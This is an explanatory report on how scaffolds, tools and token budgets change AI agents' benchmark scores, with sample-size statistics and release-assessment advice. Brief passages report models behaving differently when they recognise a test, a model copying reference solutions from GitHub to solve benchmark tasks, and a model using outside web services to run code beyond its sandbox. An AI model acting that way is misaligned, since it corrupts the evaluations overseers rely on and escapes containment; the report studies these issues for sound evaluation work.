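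Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. This can distort a comparison of scaffolds if one scaffold's instructions resemble an exam and the other's resemble ordinary work. The new scaffold might score higher because the model tries harder in it, and the testers would wrongly attribute the gain to its tools. It helps to use the same task wording in both scaffolds and to search the transcripts for refusals, abandoned attempts and remarks about being tested. However, the International Network warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

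### How many tasks are enough

Suppose testers try an old scaffold on 100 tasks and a new one on 100 different tasks of the same kind. The old one solves 40% and the new one 48%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40\times0.60}{100}+\frac{0.48\times0.52}{100}}\approx 0.07,$$

or 7 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the estimate is 8 points plus or minus about 14. The new scaffold might be 6 points worse or 22 points better.

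To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8 points at the 5% significance level, the testers need that difference to be about 2.8 standard errors. (This is the 1.96 above plus 0.84 for the 80% chance.) The standard error therefore has to fall from 7 points to about 2.9. Because it shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, cutting it by a factor of 2.45 takes six times as many:

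$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.40\times0.60+0.48\times0.52)}{0.08^2}\approx 600 \text{ per scaffold.}$$

The testers can manage with far fewer if they run both scaffolds on the same tasks. Much of the variation in the first design comes from the tasks themselves, since one scaffold may happen to get an easier set. When both attempt the same tasks, this variation largely cancels, and only the tasks that one scaffold solves and the other doesn't affect the difference. If $d$ is the share of such tasks, the requirement becomes

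$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-0.08^2)}{0.08^2}.$$

If the results were unrelated, the two scaffolds would disagree on about half the tasks, and the formula would again give 600. In Liu and Han's first round of runs, two scaffolds with the same model disagreed on about 14% of tasks. At that rate, about 165 shared tasks are enough, instead of 1,200 separate ones, although an exact test needs somewhat more.

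Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) expresses the same point through the correlation between the two sets of results:

$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\rho}.$$

Here $SE_A$ and $SE_B$ are the standard errors of the two scores and $\rho$ is the correlation. In the example, the scaffolds disagree on 14 of the 100 tasks. The new one solves 11 of these and the old one solves the other 3. The correlation is then about 0.73, and the standard error of the difference falls from 7 points to 3.7. The evidence is still borderline, because an exact test of an 11–3 split gives p = 0.057. Liu and Han got the same split, and so the same p-value, when they compared Claude Code with mini-SWE-agent on Claude Opus 5.5, but they used 391 tasks, so the difference was only 2 points.

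Small test sets are a serious limitation. Liu and Han calculate that if two scaffolds' results disagree on 14% of tasks, one run of each on 45 tasks can't reach an 80% chance of detecting any difference, however large. With about 445 tasks, one run of each could detect a difference of about 5 points. The collection must be larger still if some tasks are used for tuning. If only 20–30% are kept for the final score, a paired test with 165 final tasks needs a collection of roughly 550 to 825. The International Network describes those percentages as a rule of thumb and accepts a smaller tuning share when the collection is large.

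Repeating runs reduces a different source of error, the chance variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36, if scores vary by a typical amount between runs. Those runs would show which agent is better on these 500 tasks, but they wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about how it would do on others. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) uses 52 runs of each pairing on a single task, which measures chance variation precisely on that task but gives very little information about the rest. For the same reason, running 100 tasks six times doesn't replace running 600 different tasks, and testers who count the repeats as separate tasks will make their intervals too narrow.

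## How much scaffolds have raised scores on software and general tasks

Published estimates of how much changing the scaffold raises a model's score range from zero to almost 50 percentage points. Nearly all of them compare scaffolds that existed at the same time, so they give only indirect evidence about gains that become possible after a model's release. A few studies come closer to re-testing an unchanged model, mostly by searching automatically for a better scaffold.

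### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR reported how much its own work could improve GPT-4's performance. It used 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, server repairs, research questions and numerical estimates. In a basic scaffold with only a command line and Python, the raw version of GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, which had further training, completed 30% in the same scaffold.

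METR then added tools for browsing and editing files to the scaffold, changed the prompts, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. The score rose to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. OpenAI's training had added about three times as much, roughly the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

The 8-point gain is close to what a re-test after release would measure, because the model dates from June 2023 and METR developed its scaffolds over roughly the year before publication. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model far more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. By the calculation in the previous section, a test of 195 tasks can reliably detect an 8-point gain only if the two scaffolds'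 results differ on no more than about a sixth of the tasks, so the real gain may well have been above zero.

METR gave reasons why its estimates could be too high or too low. It had chosen tasks on which its agents were likely to have some success, which tends to exaggerate differences between agents. But it could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's interface, and it left out obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations.

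### Studies that find large differences

Zhang and colleagues collected some gains much larger than the almost ten points that Claude Opus 4.5 gained on SWE-bench Pro in Claude Code. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard recorded 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the SWE-agent scaffold and 34% in the leaderboard's own generalist scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% respectively, and the gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 points. These figures compare two scaffolds at one date, and SWE-agent is specialized for this kind of task. They show that a test using a general-purpose scaffold can miss most of a model's ability to repair software.

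Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment with GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their full scaffold shortened the history, retried failed tool calls and checked the work, which their minimal scaffold did not do. The full scaffold could also detect repeated actions and return to an earlier state. Moving from the minimal to the full scaffold raised GLM-5.1's score from 52.5% to 65.5% and the other two models' scores by 8.5 points each. Changing the model while keeping the same scaffold moved the score by only 2.5 to 5 points.

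Starace compared three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, with five models and three attempts at each question. The first scaffold was plain ReAct, the second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress, and the third made the model write a complete plan before using any tools. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 6 points across the three scaffolds.

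The 28-point gap for Opus leaves out attempts affected by a software fault in Anthropic's interface, and it falls to 14 points if those attempts count as failures. ReAct had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Opus gained about equally from both planning scaffolds, so their shared tools may explain much of the improvement. Starace also ran every model with its built-in reasoning turned off, so a scaffold that requires a plan may be supplying planning that the model would normally do itself.

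The gap can be just as wide on everyday office work. In *EverydayBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed 25 of 77 such tasks in Codex, 17 in Goose, 16 in Pi and 10 in Qwen Code. All four scaffolds were available at the time of the test, so the gap is another measure of how much lower a score testers can get by choosing the wrong one.

### Studies that find small differences

In February 2026, METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code over ReAct with Opus 4.5, or for OpenAI's Codex over Triframe with GPT-5. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5% of the resampled results, so Codex was, if anything, slightly worse. To check whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, METR raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens per task, which barely changed the measurement.

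One possible reason is that people normally correct Codex and Claude Code as they work, but nobody did so in METR's tests. In the transcripts, GPT-5 in Codex often finished with a report offering further help, though there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code completed its four-step plan, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thought that small changes to the prompts might help moderately. It also left open whether GPT-5-Codex, a related model, would do better in Codex. It doubted that the time horizon would more than double, but even a doubling would matter to a risk assessment.

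In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired the benchmark that had shown the large gain for Opus 4.5. They ran three open-weight models on all 642 tasks in three scaffolds: mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi, which has file tools like OpenCode's. Scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Overall, the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%.

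The figure of 0.3% sounds negligible, but when each attempt simply passes or fails, even an important difference explains little of the variance. Suppose half of all attempts use a scaffold that solves 45.9% of the tasks and half use one that solves 55.4%, as in the Opus 4.5 comparison. The scaffold then explains

$$\frac{0.0475^2}{0.5065\times0.4935}\approx 0.009,$$

or 0.9% of the variance. (The numerator is the square of each scaffold's distance from the average, and the denominator is the total variance.) In Dan and colleagues' experiment, 0.3% corresponds to a 3-point range between the scaffolds' average scores, from 92.2% for Pi to 95.2% for OpenCode.

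A scaffold can't raise scores this close to 100% by much. On the 51 hardest tasks, where there is more room for improvement, the scaffold's effect depended on the model. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of these tasks in every scaffold, whereas Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode.

Scaffolds also seem to make a modest difference on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer work. Liu and Han report that scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the model fixed, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the scaffold fixed. Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 7.2 points across three scaffolds. Most of these results come from single runs, so some of the variation is chance.

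Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks. With the same model, scores differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds. But Vats and Golev gave all three scaffolds nearly the same system prompt and the same written guidance on debugging and testing. Much of the difference between scaffolds is in their prompts and guidance, so this probably made the gaps in scores smaller than users would find.

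Each of these studies, and Liu and Han's own, made its comparisons at a single date. In Liu and Han's study, switching between three capable scaffolds changed about as many results as a rerun did.

### Why the results disagree

Estimates of how much scaffolds matter relative to models depend heavily on which models a study includes. Zhang and colleagues found that scaffolds caused 7.8 times as much variance as models, but they had picked three models because they were close together on a leaderboard. Agents' Last Exam covered twelve models, some much weaker than others, and the models seemed to matter far more. The scaffold effects are closer when measured in points, at 8.5 to 13 in Zhang and colleagues' study and 4.9 to 7.2 in Agents' Last Exam.

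The quality of the weaker scaffold explains more. The largest gaps come from comparisons with a scaffold that lacks basic functions, serves a different purpose or connects badly to the test, like the minimal adapter that lowered one model's score by more than 50 points in the *Claw-SWE-Bench* study. The studies with small effects mostly compare mature, widely used scaffolds. Developers can easily build a bad scaffold by accident. In its 2024 experiment, METR found that two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's own very simple scaffold with the same model.

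For a release assessment, avoiding a bad scaffold therefore usually matters more than choosing among good ones. A developer that tests in a capable scaffold has probably captured most of what another general-purpose scaffold would give. Testing in a poor one could understate the model's score by tens of points, and outsiders would close that gap as soon as they tried a better scaffold.

The format a scaffold requires for actions also affects scores. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) varied only this format on 15 customer-service tasks. All three models scored highest, or tied for highest, with structured tool calling and lowest with ReAct. GPT-4o scored 27 points lower with ReAct than with structured tool calling. That is a difference of only four tasks, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, although its direction was consistent across models.

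Training can make a model dependent on a particular scaffold's format. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's transcripts lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while the untuned models' scores varied far less. This could help explain why OpenAI's models do well in Codex on *EverydayBench*. It could also skew comparisons that run every model in one standard scaffold, since that scaffold may resemble the one used in one developer's training but not another's.

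Faults in the benchmark can also produce score differences. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in the original SWE-bench Pro. They also found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. After they blocked access, the model still solved only 237 of those 351. The Opus 4.5 comparison used the original benchmark, so copying or faulty tests could explain part of the score gap.

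A scaffold that uses far more tokens doesn't necessarily score much higher. In Vats and Golev's study, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose and scored 2 points higher with one model and 8 points higher with the other. They also cite a case in which Opus 4.5 did worse in the scaffold that used 65 times as many tokens. These comparisons are between scaffolds, so they don't show how much a larger token budget adds within a single one.

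The kind of task seems to matter more. The three scaffolds Vats and Golev tested scored similarly in most categories, but on tasks that required writing a new program, OpenHands solved 69% and the other two each solved 38%. Each model had only eight such tasks. A larger study also found that the effect of a scaffold depends on the task, which bears directly on whether gains shrink as models improve.

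### Do stronger models gain less?

One might expect a better model to gain less from a scaffold, because it makes fewer mistakes for the scaffold to catch and its developer has probably trained it to plan, use tools and check its work. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Beyond the Model*, using public leaderboard results and new experiments.

The leaderboard results show how much more of SWE-bench Verified a model solved in a complex scaffold than in mini-SWE-agent. The last column, calculated from these results, gives the gain as a share of the tasks that the model failed in mini-SWE-agent.

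| Scaffold | Model | Score in mini-SWE-agent | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 13.6 | 29% |
| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 5.5 | 16% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 9.6 | 20% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 4.1 | 12% |
| "Tools" | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 10.4 | 22% |
| "Tools" | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 7.5 | 21% |
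| "Tools" | Claude 4 Opus | 67.6% | 5.6 | 17% |

In every case, the stronger model gained fewer points, partly because it had fewer failures left to fix. The "Tools" scaffold removed almost the same share of failures for both Sonnet models, although its gain was three points smaller for the stronger one. The gains from OpenHands and SWE-agent fell too much for the smaller number of failures to explain fully.

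Hu and colleagues ran ten open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Among the Qwen models, OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent narrowed from about 6 points for the weakest to 2.7 for the strongest, or from about 18 tasks to 8. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode gave little help to the weakest, DeepSeek-R1, and more to those in the middle. The strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. Hu and colleagues suggest that weak models can't use a complex scaffold reliably, while strong ones can solve many of the tasks without it.

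On less familiar tasks, OpenCode no longer helped weaker models more than stronger ones. These tasks came from ProgramBench, where an agent must write a whole program from scratch that behaves like an existing one, and GitTaskBench, which consists of open-ended jobs involving other people's code. On ProgramBench, only the latest models consistently benefited from OpenCode. On the full set of 200 ProgramBench programs, the strongest Qwen model scored 42.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 52.3% in Claude Code, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1% and 52.8%.

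Hu and colleagues added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time to find out where these gains came from. Helper agents with jobs specific to ProgramBench, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised the score by 5.9 points for the Qwen model and 4.5 for the DeepSeek model. Helper agents with general roles, such as "architecture design", lowered the score. Compressing the history also lowered it, by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because the agent lost details it needed later. With all the components combined, including better file tools, the scaffold came within about two points of Claude Code's score.

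*EvoHarnessBench* (2026) offers further evidence that more components don't necessarily help. It compared Claude Code given only the skills or helper agents relevant to each task with Claude Code given a growing collection of them. The larger collection of skills raised the pass rate from 29.3% to 30.2% on one set of tasks and didn't change it on another. The larger collection of helper agents slightly lowered the pass rate on both.

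Developers have worked on bug-fixing for years, and Hu and colleagues think the models they tested may have been trained specifically for it, which would explain why the scaffold now adds little there. If so, small gains on bug-fixing are weak evidence about tasks that developers have not trained for. These may include some dangerous tasks, which developers have good reason not to train for. However, Hu and colleagues, like Starace, ran the models with reasoning turned off, which may have increased what the scaffold could add, especially for the strongest models.

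Starace's results show a similar split by difficulty. On the easier GAIA questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, as the shrinkage argument predicts. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Haiku's accuracy remained low in every scaffold, whereas Opus answered more questions correctly with a better one. But the other leading models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not clearly gain from the planner, actor and rater.

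Evidence on teams of agents is also mixed. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) compared teams with a single agent, using three models of increasing strength. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the team's advantage fell from 19 points with the weakest model to 2 with the strongest. On one measure of travel planning, the team scored 16 points higher than the single agent with the middle model but 23 points lower with the strongest. All three models were small by 2026 standards, so the decline may not continue with frontier models.

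*PublicAgent* (2025) argues the opposite, that specialised agents help regardless of the model's strength. In its data-analysis system, the agents had an average win rate of 97.5% even with the strongest model tested. But a win rate measures only how often the fuller system did better, so it could stay near 100% even as the improvement became very small.

These results suggest that stronger models gain less from scaffolds on short, familiar tasks with clear success criteria, but they don't justify assuming the same for long or unfamiliar tasks. *EverydayBench* is a partial exception, because Codex's lead over Qwen Code on varied office work fell from 15 tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna to 5 with the stronger GPT-6 Sol. With only 77 tasks and two models, this comparison is too small to settle the question.

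### Improving an unchanged model after release

Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested one model in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, which is close to a true re-test after release, and found no significant gain. But the developers of a commercial product also have to consider cost, speed and many kinds of user. Someone who wants the highest possible score on one kind of task can search directly for a scaffold that achieves it, and can have an AI agent do the searching.

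The Darwin Gödel Machine, the best-known example of a self-improving scaffold, starts with one simple coding agent that has a command line and an editing tool. The agent rewrites its own code, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks. The system keeps good versions in an archive and chooses among them for further modification, so it can explore several lines of development at once. The underlying model never changes. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the method raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 20% to 50% on a subset of SWE-bench, and a similar system called SICA went from 17% to 53%.

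*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes some of what SICA's agent invented during its search, including a better file editor and tools for finding where a program defines a function or variable. Human engineers also build such tools into scaffolds. The search seems to have added tools that were missing from a very bare starting scaffold.

Other results with the same model support this reading. Starace cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. The tasks were not identical, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but 50% is hardly beyond what people could achieve with a hand-built scaffold. Most of the 30-point rise therefore probably comes from starting with a weak baseline. The rise does show that automation can replace skilled labour in building a scaffold, so more people could obtain the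 gain.

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the main later systems that changed how the search works. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, since a mediocre version can lead to good ones. Group-Evolving Agents combines changes from different branches, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine improves a reviewer agent alongside the coding agent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which instead changes its own scaffold, particularly its tools, while it works on a problem.

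*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* reports that one of the 2026 successors, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved 78.3% of 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In Liu and Han's tests on nearly the whole benchmark, the same model solved roughly 63–68% of tasks in three ordinary scaffolds. This suggests a gain of ten points or more over good existing scaffolds, which would be more interesting than a large gain over a bare one. But the 60 tasks may be easier than average, and the standard error on a sample that small is about 5 points.

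A search that picks the best of many agents by their scores on the final tasks also tends to overstate the gain. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* mentions a method, AIDE², that reduces this problem by keeping a change only if it passes a hidden evaluation.

Zhang and colleagues cite the result that comes closest to a re-test of a recent frontier model. In April 2026, about a month after OpenAI released GPT-5.4, an automated search over scaffolds raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0%. The initial score suggests that the starting scaffold was already reasonably good, but a better one may have been available at release, in which case part of the 7.3-point gain was obtainable then.

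*ReCreate* (2026) argues that such searches could still improve scaffolds a lot, because human-designed scaffolds each miss problems that others solve. Five leading scaffolds using GPT-4o had 52 solved software issues in common out of 300, and the best of them missed 37 that at least one other solved. Some of this difference is chance, since rerunning the same agent will also solve a few problems it missed before. GPT-4o is also an old model. But a user who can check the answers could run several scaffolds and keep whichever result works, which would give a higher success rate than any single score in a release assessment.

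Developers can also run these searches before release. If they start from the best public scaffold, search on one set of tasks and measure the result on another, the assessment can include some of the improvement that outsiders would otherwise find later.

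## What retrieval, web search and code execution add

A better scaffold helps a model make fuller use of the abilities it already has, while a tool can supply something it lacks, such as a fact, an exact calculation, a check on its work or a way to act. The gain from a tool depends on which of these the task requires. When developers test the same model with and without tools, the difference in scores ranges from under 3 points on research mathematics to more than 50 on reading charts.

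### Missing facts

In retrieval, a program compares the question with a stored collection of documents and puts the most similar passages into the model's context. In web search, the model writes its own queries and chooses which pages to open. Both give the model text it never saw in training, or saw too rarely to remember. They should help most with questions about recent events, obscure details or private files. They should help very little with a puzzle that already contains everything needed to solve it, and they cannot supply know-how that nobody has written down.

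Web search can raise a model's accuracy well above its earlier published score. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT agent, which can always browse the web, with OpenAI's model o3. OpenAI gave o3 a browser too, to make the comparison fair. With browsing, o3's accuracy was 95.4% on SimpleQA, a set of four thousand short factual questions, and 96.6% on PersonQA, which asks about people. OpenAI notes that these results are better than those in o3's original system card (the report a developer publishes with a model) because the original tests did not allow browsing.

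Humanity's Last Exam is a harder case for search because its designers tried to exclude questions that a quick search could answer. It has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects. In the table, the scores for the last two Fable models and Opus 5 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, and R&D World (2026) collected the others from developers' publications. The last two columns are calculated from the scores.

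| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |

With 2,500 questions, the standard error of each score is about 1 point, so chance is unlikely to explain even the smallest gain. The models that did better without tools generally gained less from them, which suggests that they already knew or could work out more of what the tools supplied. But the set-ups differed between models. In Anthropic's tests, "with tools" meant code execution as well as search, so the scores can't show how much each contributed.

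The newest scores are higher. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 74.2% with tools for that model, 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It lists no scores without tools on this exam, so the rise from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 could come from a better model, better use of tools or both.

### Exact computation and feedback

Code execution lets the model run programs it writes. A language model can make mistakes when it multiplies long numbers or counts thousands of items, but a short program does both exactly. The larger benefit is usually feedback, because an error message or a failed test shows the model that an attempt didn't work while it can still try again.

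Code execution should therefore help a lot with programming, data analysis and numerical problems. The same should be true of formal mathematics, because a proof checker (a program that verifies every step of a proof) can reject a faulty argument. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, a task that relies on this kind of feedback. Code execution should help much less with a legal judgement or a literary essay, because no program can check whether the answer is good.

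Two visual tests in Anthropic's system card show large gains from tools. Chartography consists of 100 questions about specialised charts, such as contour maps and wind roses. Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% from the image alone, and 86.2% when it could also crop the image and run code, which let it enlarge part of a chart or measure the position of a line. In BenchCAD, the model sees several views of a machine part and writes a program that draws it. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how far the drawn shape overlaps the original. Tools raised it from 0.437 to 0.843, probably because the model could run its program and compare the result with the pictures.

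On ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, Anthropic found that tools raised Claude Mythos 5.1's score only from 91.3% to 93.9%. The model attempted each of the 49 problems four times, so the difference is 5 correct attempts out of 196, which could easily be chance. The score without tools also left less than 9 percentage points to gain.

A tool can add less to a better model. In Anthropic's later comparison, Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% on Chartography without tools, compared with 44.8% for Fable 5.1. Tools could therefore raise the newer model's score by at most 27 points, whereas they raised the older model's score by 44 points in the system card's test.

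### Software and interfaces

A model can describe how to change a spreadsheet or book a flight, but it needs an interface to do either. Without tools, its score on such tasks is zero by design, so testers should compare a better interface with a basic one rather than with no tools. The better interface should help most when the model already knows what to do and the basic one makes the action slow or unreliable. It should help little if the model doesn't understand the job, or if a command line already does everything required.

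Document work is an intermediate case, because a model can read a PDF directly but may read it badly. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports results on GDP.pdf, a set of 100 prompts about real documents. Fable 5 passed 29.8% under strict marking, 72.7% in Anthropic's internal scaffold and 87.6% with Python tools. An assessor who ran only the first test would have missed most of what the model could do with these documents.

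Developers can also expand what a tool can do after release. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it limited the agent's command line to downloading images and certain datasets, and said it might revisit the limit. It also switched off the product's memory. A release assessment would therefore need to cover the tools as OpenAI might later configure them, as well as the restricted versions available at launch.

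### Models trained to use their tools

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews three early systems. Toolformer was a small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It did better than GPT-3, which was about 26 times its size, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. WebGPT learned to answer questions with a web browser and cite its sources. Memory retrieval found text similar to the passage a model was predicting. Davidson and colleagues equate the gains, on the tests that suited each system best, to those from at least 13 times more training compute.

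Toolformer and WebGPT were both further trained to use their tools, so their gains combine the effects of the tools and the training. Before release, developers now commonly train models to search and run code. Comparing such a model's performance with and without these tools shows how much it loses without tools it was trained to use. An unfamiliar laboratory program or debugger may add much less at first, even if it is just as useful in principle.

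To separate the effect of tool training from the effect of the tool itself, an assessor can test the model before and after tool training, each time with and without the tool. The relevant result depends on whether the actor can train the model to use the tool. This training can take little compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it took about 0.1% of the original training compute for Toolformer and 0.01% for WebGPT.

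### When search finds the answer key

Web search can raise a model's score for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. OpenAI explains that many of its risk evaluations are meant to measure whether a model can reason through a problem, and a model that finds the solution online hasn't shown that it can. But an attacker can also use the web, so finding a relevant scientific paper is a real gain, unlike finding the benchmark's own answers, since no such answers exist for a real attack.

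On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked the model's search and page-reading tools from sources known to discuss the exam. It then used Claude Opus 5 to review every transcript for answers taken from such sources, and counted confirmed cases as wrong. The review catches leaks that the blocklist misses, but marking all those answers wrong can be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of the questions anyway. If an agent gets 65 of 100 questions right and reviewers find that it looked up 5 of those answers, its score without the leaks could be anywhere from 60% to 65%. Rerunning the 5 questions with the source blocked, as Dan and colleagues did on SWE-bench Pro, would narrow the range.

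It is safer to use questions whose answers are not public. GAIA has one set of questions with public answers and another whose answers only the organisers hold. Starace had planned to check the results on the second set but did not. All three scaffolds had web access, so leaked answers could have raised any of their scores.

Leaked test problems can also make a tool look less useful than it is. ArXivMath takes its problems from recent paper abstracts, and Anthropic could not rule out that some were in Mythos 5.1's training data. If the model remembered answers, its score without tools would be too high and the apparent gain from tools too small. Testers can avoid this by writing problems after the model's training data cutoff.

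Restricting the search tool makes a test cleaner and safer, but a downstream developer need not apply the same restriction. Anthropic found that a model able to open any web address could use outside services to run code beyond its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic therefore allowed the model to open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. An assessor worried about developers who leave the tool unrestricted should also test it that way, inside an environment that can contain it.

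### When tools lower the score

A faulty tool can make a capable model look weak. The software fault in Starace's GAIA experiment interrupted many of the Claude models' runs. Counting the interrupted runs as failures, rather than excluding them, narrowed the gap between the best and worst scaffolds from 22 points to 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the harder questions, but widened it from 3 points to 13 for Claude Opus 4.7 on the easier questions.

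Testers can guard against this by including a few tasks that are trivial with a working tool and by recording every failed call. They should also check that the models being compared have the same tool. Starace's search function used each provider's own search service where one existed, so part of any difference between providers could come from the search engines.

Better use of a tool can also expose errors in the answer key. ChatGPT agent scored 91.4% on SimpleQA, below o3 with browsing. When OpenAI examined the answers, it found cases where the agent's more thorough research had revealed possible flaws in the key, for example where Wikipedia may be wrong. Checking for such flaws by reading a sample of the answers marked wrong takes little effort.

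Finally, a tool may come with a larger token budget. According to a summary titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens on the exam with tools, and its history was compressed. Anthropic capped Fable 5.1 at 1 million tokens with and without tools, and did not compress its history. The larger budget may therefore be part of the reason Mythos Preview gained 7.9 points from tools and Fable 5.1 gained 4.1.

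### Why separate gains do not add up

Some tools are worth much more in combination. Suppose an agent solves a problem in 20% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. Ten attempts are of little use to someone who can't tell which one is right, because picking at random still gives 20%. A tool that checks answers doesn't help much with a single attempt either, if the agent can't try again. Together, they allow the user to keep any correct answer, and the chance of at least one in $k$ attempts is

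$$1-(1-p)^k,$$

where $p$ is the success rate of one attempt.

| | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 20% | 20% |
| Perfect checker | 20% | 89% |

In this example, the two changes add 69 points together but nothing separately. Real gains are usually smaller, because attempts at the same problem tend to fail for the same reasons and checkers make mistakes. If the checker accepts every correct answer but also one in ten wrong answers, and the user submits the first answer it accepts, the success rate after ten attempts falls from 89% to 69%. More attempts can't raise it above 71%, the share of accepted answers that are correct.

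Davidson and colleagues found this kind of interaction in early systems. WebGPT improved further when it generated several answers and kept the best. Parsel, which broke a programming problem into parts and tested combinations of solutions, had a 75% higher pass rate than sampling programs directly. Davidson and colleagues did not determine how much all such techniques could improve performance together.

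Other tools substitute for each other. If a stored collection contains the same facts as the web, giving a model web search as well as retrieval may add nothing, although either tool would help a model that had neither. Summing their separate gains would then overestimate the combined gain.

An assessor can measure the interaction between tools $A$ and $B$ by running four tests on the same tasks:

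$$I=S_{AB}-S_A-S_B+S_0.$$

Here $S_0$ is the score with neither tool, $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the scores with only one tool, and $S_{AB}$ is the score with both. A positive $I$ means that the tools help each other, and a negative $I$ means that they overlap. Testing every combination of five tools would require 32 tests, which is often too expensive, so the assessor can instead test the full set and then remove one tool at a time to see which ones matter. Tools that can replace each other should also be removed together, because removing search alone will barely lower the score if the agent can still retrieve the same facts.

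## Choosing the token budget for the test

Testers have to limit how many tokens a model can use on each attempt, and they often set the limit by habit or to save money. If the limit is too low, a model can fail a task only because it ran out of tokens. A very high limit makes the tests expensive and may reveal nothing new. Studies from 2026, many of them by AISI, show that the useful limit differs greatly between kinds of task and tends to rise with newer models.

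A token budget normally covers what the model reads and writes, and an agent rereads its context at every step. A run of 100 steps with an average context of 100,000 tokens therefore uses 10 million tokens, of which the model writes only a small part. This repeated input drives the cost of coding agents, according to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026).

### Scaffolds that can use a larger budget

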